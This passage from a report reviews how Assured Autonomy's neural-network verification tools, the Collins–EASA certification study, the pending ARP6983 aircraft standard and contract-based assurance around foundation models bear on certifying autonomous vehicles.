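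It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the portal. The description dates from August 2021 and refers to the program as ongoing. Access required permission, which could deter an engineer who only wanted to try something out.

The tools have lasted better where their developers kept working on them. Tumlin and colleagues distribute NNV3 from their own public code repository, where automatic tests run after every change. BehaVerify installs with a single command. An engineer who wants to use the program's methods today would do better to start from a developer's repository than from the portal.

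### Collins and European aviation rules

Civil aviation rules give mathematical proof a clearer role than the military's testing manual does. Since 2011, a supplement to the main software standard for airliners has let manufacturers use formal methods as evidence, in some cases instead of tests. But the standard depends on engineers being able to trace code to written requirements, which is impossible for a trained network.

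Collins worked on this problem with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe. In slides on the work, Cofer (2023) reports that the study proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for several certification objectives, with validation by EASA. "Anticipated" means that regulators expect to accept such evidence, not that they have certified an aircraft based on it.

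Cofer distinguishes two questions that a proof could help to answer. The first, stability, is whether a small disturbance to a familiar input can greatly change the output. The second, which he calls robustness, is how the network behaves near the edge of the conditions it was designed for.

The study's example network estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last, the same task as in the benchmark Collins gave the verification competition. When Tumlin and colleagues tried 62 of the benchmark's problems, NNV3 and the MathWorks library each proved 10 properties and found counterexamples to 47. The tools can therefore give a definite answer about an industrial network, although a regulator would still have to choose the limits.

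The EASA study was a separate contract from Assured Autonomy, but the two were linked through people. According to the seL4 Summit, a conference on a formally verified operating system, Cofer had represented Collins in Assured Autonomy and had already served on a committee that wrote certification guidance for aviation software. The study's results could still reach the military, because Collins sells to both civil and military customers. A company that has to prove something about a network for a civil regulator already has the staff and tools to do the same for the Pentagon.

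EASA has also published guidance on AI. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, cites the second issue of EASA's concept paper, which covers networks that assist people or work alongside them. It also cites a proposed third issue that would extend the guidance to symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. The extension would cover ANSR's hybrid systems and the trial-and-error training that the Pentagon's manual excludes.

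### The missing aircraft standard

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, which SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE announced its working group in June 2019. ProcessOnline's *Verifying and Validating AI in Safety-Critical Systems*, an article that promotes MathWorks' software, describes the standard as still under development, though the two bodies may have finished it since.

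In the meantime, engineers can try to fit a network into the existing rules. They have worked out how to do this for a network that reads runway signs, but only for uses where a failure would have limited consequences. A network that steers an aircraft would face much stricter requirements.

The standard's only evident connection to Assured Autonomy is its subject. But it may matter more to the program's tools than anything else described here, because it could determine whether regulators will accept a proof, and it would do so for all suppliers at once.

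### Proving the interfaces instead of the model

Vehicle developers increasingly want to use foundation models, large general-purpose networks such as those behind chatbots, to interpret scenes and plan actions. SRI, one of the ANSR teams, is combining such models with logic programming, according to its *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)*. Existing verifiers are nowhere near able to analyze foundation models. Even the tiny vision transformers in the 2026 competition were too hard for NNV, and a foundation model can have billions of parameters. Tumlin and colleagues have started extending star sets to transformers, but a method that works on small ones would still be far from working on foundation models.

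Zheng, Johnson and 12 colleagues argue that engineers should stop trying to make the model the trusted part of the system. They say engineers should instead put clear boundaries around the model and prove what they can about those boundaries, the software outside them and the safeguards.

When a delivery robot approaches a pedestrian, for example, a model turns camera images into a symbolic description, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. A contract specifies the description's units, its expected accuracy and the conditions in which it should be reliable, such as daylight and a clean lens. If those conditions aren't met, the model has to output "unknown" instead of a guess. A planner then uses the description to choose a path. Runtime assurance protects the robot if something goes wrong.

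This can make a proof very easy. Suppose that, under the contract, a pedestrian's reported position is never off by more than 1 meter, and the planner always keeps the robot at least 4 meters from that position. The robot then stays at least 3 meters from the pedestrian, however large the model is. But the proof assumes that the contract holds, which only tests and monitors can support. The proof also doesn't cover pedestrians the model fails to report.

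Zheng and colleagues recognize this weakness. They warn against treating the symbolic description as the truth, because sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions carry over into it. They would also let foundation models help draft contracts, for instance from a technical manual, provided that other software checks the draft for contradictions and engineers compare it with the system's behavior.

Much of this was already in Assured Autonomy. Neema's conditional evidence had the same structure, and Collins used contracts and monitors on the taxiing aircraft. The agenda keeps that part of the program but drops the attempt to prove properties of the largest networks. This seems right for foundation models. For small networks, such as those for collision avoidance, direct proof is still practical and gives stronger evidence than a contract that engineers have only tested.

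*ScenicProver* (2025), which builds on Berkeley's Scenic language, shows how the approach might work on a simulated drone flying along a wall in the wind. Separate contracts cover the drone's position estimates and its controllers. Together they imply that the drone stays in its corridor whenever wind and other conditions are within rated limits. Only conditions outside those limits require simulating the whole drone.

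DARPA's 2022 objection applies here too. If a model reports ten times per second and breaks its contract in one report out of a thousand, the fallback takes over about every 100 seconds. Verified safeguards can prevent collisions, but the vehicle will get little done unless the model becomes more reliable.
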